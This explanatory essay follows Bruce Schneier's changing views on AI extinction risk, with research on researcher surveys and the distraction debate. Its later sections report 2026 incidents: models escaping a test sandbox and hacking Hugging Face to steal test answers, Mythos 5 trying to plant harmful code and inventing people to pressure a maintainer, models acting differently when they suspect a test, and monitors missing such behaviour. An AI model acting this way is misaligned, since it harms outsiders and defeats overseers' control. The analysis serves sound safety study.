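The largest survey of AI researchers comes close to what the LessWrong commenter wanted, although it covered researchers in general rather than the signers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. They ran the survey in autumn 2023, a few months after the statement.

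Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent at most one.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
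| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

These answers make Schneier's flat denial look like a minority view among AI researchers, but they don't test it directly. He denied only that AI threatens extinction, and none of the three versions separates extinction from disempowerment. Someone who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines would therefore also give a high number.

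The median probability in the second row is twice that in the first. It should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two versions, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought a vivid scenario to mind.

Wording can matter far more than that. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers' answers probably vary less with wording, but their median of 5% is still less reliable than a measured accident rate.

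Only 15% of the people contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but leaves room for bias. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award. By October 2026, AI was solving long-standing open problems, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the fears this has caused among mathematicians. Misjudging the speed of progress doesn't mean the respondents' extinction estimates were too low, but it is a good reason to treat the survey as a record of past opinion.

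Many of the researchers evidently share the ethics camp's worries while also giving extinction or disempowerment a probability that the safety camp would take seriously. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For false information such as deepfakes, 86% said "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality.

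More recent evidence is patchier. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues had found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. Neither survey can show whether studying the arguments convinces people or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

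Some of the highest recent estimates come from individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. One can't average these figures, because they cover different periods and conditions, and people with alarming estimates have more reason to announce them.

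*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard using a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public or experts think.

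In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 survey as its human benchmark. The study tested 241 language models from 33 developers on the first question, with five runs for each model. The 10% in the title is twice the researchers' median. The result is curious, but it is not an independent expert opinion, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this question.

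### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction claim could be true of what people worry about or pay attention to, where donors send money, or what governments do. The best experimental evidence covers only the first. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in the journal PNAS in which participants encountered warnings about existential risk from AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the warnings made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about current harms.

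This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and directs it at the most dramatic threat. But a participant gives up nothing by worrying, whereas a lawmaker who gives a week to one bill can't give that week to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

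In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp, analysed Google search data from January 2022 onwards. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 ethics-camp topics, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell slightly as interest in existential risk rose, while searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went up.

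The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search. Grunewald himself thinks this assumption is false and calls the evidence weak. A lawsuit or a new product could easily raise or lower searches for copyright at the same time.

He also found no sign that donors were abandoning the ethics camp. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the statement, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. However, foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the second award may reflect priorities set before the statement. The figures also can't show how much the group would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

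The evidence from government action was more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about extinction had pushed these subjects aside. But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence for the distraction claim. The organisers had explained that other international and national bodies were already handling present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work.

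Swoboda and colleagues reviewed the distraction claim in 2025 and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. They also pointed out that even where politicians do focus on future AI, someone still has to show that talk of extinction caused that focus. That is a fair demand, but growth alone can't rule out distraction, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

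Grunewald's data and the Hoes and Gilardi experiments both compare extinction with other harms from AI. Richards and colleagues had also warned that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Neither study tested that, even though the statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war.

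## What Schneier has said since, and what AI systems have done

Schneier made a version of the distraction claim himself in September 2023, about four months after his blog post. It appeared in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, which he wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders for the New York Times and reposted on his blog as *AI Risks*. In 2025 he endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and in 2026 he wrote a series of pieces about AI systems that had attacked other people's computers.

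### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

Schneier and Sanders's 2023 essay sorts people who warn about AI into three groups by what they seem to want. The doomsayers are roughly the safety camp, including Hinton and Bengio, and the reformers are roughly the ethics camp. The warriors talk about AI as a matter of national security or competition with China. Schneier and Sanders think some warriors are sincere and others are after money.

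Schneier and Sanders mostly side with the reformers, whose concerns they call "well documented and urgent". They are much harsher on the doomsayers, and spend more time on the movement's wealthy supporters than on its arguments. Their only direct reply to those arguments is Brooks's claim that people will see existential dangers coming in time to change course. They don't want people to dismiss the "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" outright, or to let them distract from more immediate concerns. They also say a civilization should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time, which is almost exactly how Hendrycks had answered the distraction claim.

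The essay lists the idea that AI could "pose a risk on par with nukes" among the doomsayers' beliefs. Schneier had made a similar comparison in his June blog post to explain why he signed the statement, but the essay doesn't mention his signature. He and Sanders were probably thinking of people who expect extinction, but by their own description Schneier was partly a doomsayer.

Schneier and Sanders see the dispute as one about who holds power. They want governments to enforce the rules that already limit corporate power and to make companies more open about how they develop AI. They also propose a "public option", AI developed under public direction as a counterweight to commercial AI. They suspect that the regulation Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for would be expensive to follow and would protect the largest companies from start-ups.

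Asking who benefits is a good way to judge lobbying, but it is much less useful for judging extinction risk, because a warning can suit a company's interests and still be true.

### The 2025 endorsement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title is their argument, and "it" means superhuman AI. In his endorsement on the book's website, Schneier calls it "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". He adds that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments", and that both should work to make AI more beneficial than harmful.

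A shorter page of praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes only the first sentence. The second made clear that a person could recommend the book without believing it. The page also omits a remark by Suzanne Spaulding, a former US homeland security official, that readers need not agree with the book's prediction.

But the page was probably shortened to save space, not to hide doubts. The shorter version keeps a statement by Jack Shanahan, a retired general, that he is sceptical that AI's current course will lead to extinction, and it cuts some of the most alarming praise, including the physicist Max Tegmark's description of AI development as a "suicide race".

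The endorsement surprised people who knew Schneier's work. In an online discussion, a long-time reader of his blog said they would have described him as scornful of worries about extinction. A commenter who had helped send out advance copies had expected Schneier, and several others on the list, to disagree strongly with the book, if they read it at all.

Others in that discussion pointed out that praise on a book cover is filtered evidence, since nobody prints the refusals. The commenter answered that the organisers had sent out few copies, mostly to people whose opinions on AI they didn't know, and had received few negative reactions. But some people who never replied may have disliked the book. The filtering makes the whole list weak evidence that the book is right, but it matters less for judging what Schneier thinks, because he chose his own words.

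People who endorse a book commit themselves to what they wrote and, more loosely, to the view that the book is worth reading. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, wrote that the book makes a compelling case that AI more capable than people would almost certainly annihilate humanity, but Schneier wrote nothing like that. His phrase "very real risks" is consistent with the catastrophic risk he had accepted in 2023, and "more beneficial than harmful" would be a strangely mild hope if he had come to expect extinction.

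The endorsement is therefore poor evidence that Schneier now believes in extinction risk, but better evidence that he had come to respect the argument for it. In 2023 he and Sanders had written of "bombastic nightmare visions", and two years later he was telling sceptics to study that argument.

### Genie behavior

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test. Schneier recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

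Schneier calls this genie behavior, meaning that an AI system completes a task in a way that the person who assigned the task did not want. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that it "isn't malicious", because the system was trying to do what OpenAI had asked. This makes the behavior hard to prevent, since a filter for bad instructions will find nothing wrong.

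Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, takes a request too literally, as when someone asks for coffee and gets a coffee plantation. A "golem" genie delivers what the person wanted but causes harm in the process, for instance by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. Ordinary mistakes and cases where an outsider tricks the system don't count as either.

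The name of the coefficient in the title is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. Schneier and Raghavan's coefficient would measure the gap between what a person asked for and what the AI system did, judged by how a reasonable person would have understood the request. They want to test AI systems in safe copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The score would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. It would also have to penalise stalling and refusing, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

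Schneier objects to journalists describing AI systems as "going rogue" in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (30 September 2026). He thinks the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies. He had used the phrase in the headline of one of his own posts in August, so he either changed his mind or had used it casually.

His account of responsibility also needs work. In July he and Raghavan had argued that users should answer only for what they plainly meant, and that when a system does something else, the misbehavior is the AI's. A reader replied that people who choose an unreliable tool should answer for the results, just as a builder answers for a bridge made with bad steel. The positions are compatible if a company is responsible both when it gives the instructions and when it sells a faulty product. But blaming "the AI"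 can excuse a company as easily as saying that the AI went rogue.

In his September post, Schneier also accuses newspapers of exaggerating. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI's systems "meddled" with US government websites, and Australian ministers were talking about legal consequences after an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) targeted a health statistics site. Schneier points out that the Australian file was already public. This is a fair correction about the damage, but it is less convincing about the agent's behaviour, because the research firm Transluce, which he quotes, found that the agent had probed the site for weaknesses and got around its controls against automated visitors.

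He ends by saying he is "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI acting on its own. That ranking is hard to reconcile with *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), an essay he published in November and adapted from a talk on 7 August at DEF CON, a hacking conference. He writes there that hacking by AI systems on their own is "potentially the most destabilizing" kind of AI hacking. He also says unprompted hacking is worse than hacking on someone's orders, because people might never find out it had happened.

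The most likely explanation is that Schneier means different things by "hacking". The September post is about attacks on computers. In the DEF CON essay, as in his 2023 RSA keynote, hacking includes finding loopholes in tax law, finance and politics. An AI system that finds a tax loophole while trying to save its owner money may do no visible damage, but thousands of such systems could drain a treasury before anyone notices. But he has not explained how the two rankings fit together.

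### The British test and its replay

Schneier says genie behavior happens because people always underspecify goals. Nobody can list every exception to a request, but people usually share enough context to guess what the speaker meant. He argues in the DEF CON essay that an AI system lacks this context, or at least doesn't understand it as people do. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher tried to train not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

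A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives some evidence about whether this explanation is right. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise, with internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI (2026) later said no real-world harm had resulted.

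AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That leaves one of the other models' 79 runs, or about 1%. AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, so neither figure measures how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

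AISI published the exact instructions it had given. After reading them, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models hadn't broken any rules but had "found loopholes in the rules". The instructions give this view some support, since their list of forbidden targets didn't include the maintainer, and no list could name every uninvolved person.

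In October, however, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, starting just before the attack. They changed Mythos 5's notes on its work so far, adding up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. If missing information had caused the attack, these details should have lowered the attack rate, but it did not fall. With all 16 details, the model continued in all 25 runs, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person.

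The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs and stopped in the other 22.

These results only partly fit Schneier's explanation. The explicit ban closed the loophole and mostly worked, as he would expect. But the model already had the context he says AI lacks. It could correctly state that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise, and it attacked anyway. A genie in a story follows the exact wording of a wish, so the three runs in which the model broke the ban don't fit the genie comparison. Schneier and Raghavan had noted in July that AI systems under pressure sometimes use tools they have been told not to use.

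Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and the clearly bad reasons always favoured carrying on. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, and that they relied heavily on the model's own account of its reasoning.

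If they are right, clearer instructions will help, but developers will also have to change what training rewards. That is much closer to what the safety camp has been asking for than to fixing careless wording.

### Whether these were early warnings

The incidents of 2026 look a lot like the early warnings that Brooks predicted and Schneier relied on. They did limited damage, became public, and came before anything catastrophic. Axios ran the headline *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* explains that people in AI safety use "warning shot" for an event that points to worse threats ahead, and calls the attack on Hugging Face the clearest example yet.

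Brooks has been right so far about the order of events, but less right about what the machines would be like. He expected bad-tempered machines, and trusted clever ones to understand the trouble they caused. Mythos 5 showed no sign of bad temper, and it understood the harm well enough to describe it when asked, but still caused it.

Future warnings may be harder to recognise, because a model that reasons its way to a harmless interpretation can also mislead the software that monitors its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune that people in the industry had long expected something like the Hugging Face attack, and that the best scientists and engineers still didn't know how to prevent it.

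AISI responded by tightening its security and monitoring, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. But Axios also reports that Altman was in Washington the week of its story, pressing for a quick release of the OpenAI model that had just broken into Hugging Face.

In July, Schneier and Raghavan had predicted that AI systems would get better at avoiding genie behavior, as they had at resisting attempts to trick them. The early evidence is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. The rate fell from 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 1% or less for Anthropic's three later models, but it rose among OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

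Both trends are hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake, so it might act differently in a real exercise. One of Schneier's readers pointed out in July that a genie benchmark of the kind he wants would have the same problem.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier write that laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies, "usually after significant preventable damage". That view of history gives little reason for confidence about extinction risk, because society can survive a broken database or even a terrible war and pass laws afterward, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

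### Power, regulation and extinction

Schneier's views on power have hardly changed since 2023. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), posted on 30 November, he argues that companies chose much of what people take to be the nature of AI. Chatbots flatter users, for example, because companies want customers. He again calls for public AI and limits on corporate power, this time including breaking up technology monopolies and making AI companies liable for what their products do.

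He has become much more pessimistic about whether governments can deliver this. In 2023 he and Sanders thought regulators could largely rely on existing rules. In an excerpt from his July essay published by the Berkman Klein Center, Schneier says any regulation would have to be global, which "feels like an impossible prospect in today's world". He expects the companies' money to defeat even national rules. According to the essay's subtitle, attempts at control are futile and policy should turn to defence.

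Part of his reason is that controlling a few companies would not be enough. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), Schneier argues that people will pass around small, freely available models without safeguards, as they already do with simple hacking tools. Having the big companies report malicious users might gain a few months at best. This argument is about people misusing AI, his main worry throughout, but it would apply equally to runaway AI, since nobody could recall a dangerous model once copies had spread widely.

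Schneier's writing on extinction has changed most clearly in how it treats the "paper-clip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence that turns the whole world into paper clips because someone told it to make as many as possible. In 2023 he and Sanders listed it among ideas that sound like science fiction, and repeated the writer Ted Chiang's view that it is a caricature of a start-up's business plan. In July 2026 he and Raghavan called it "the ultimate golem genie", which makes it an extreme case of something AI systems already do. They add that AI cannot yet redirect the world's production.

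"Not yet" is a much weaker claim than "no risk". Schneier now accepts the first step of the safety camp's argument, that capable systems pursue their tasks in ways nobody intended. He has not endorsed the later steps, in which such a system resists correction and succeeds. Since June 2023, he is not known to have publicly repeated or withdrawn his denial that AI could cause extinction, or to have said how likely he thinks extinction is.
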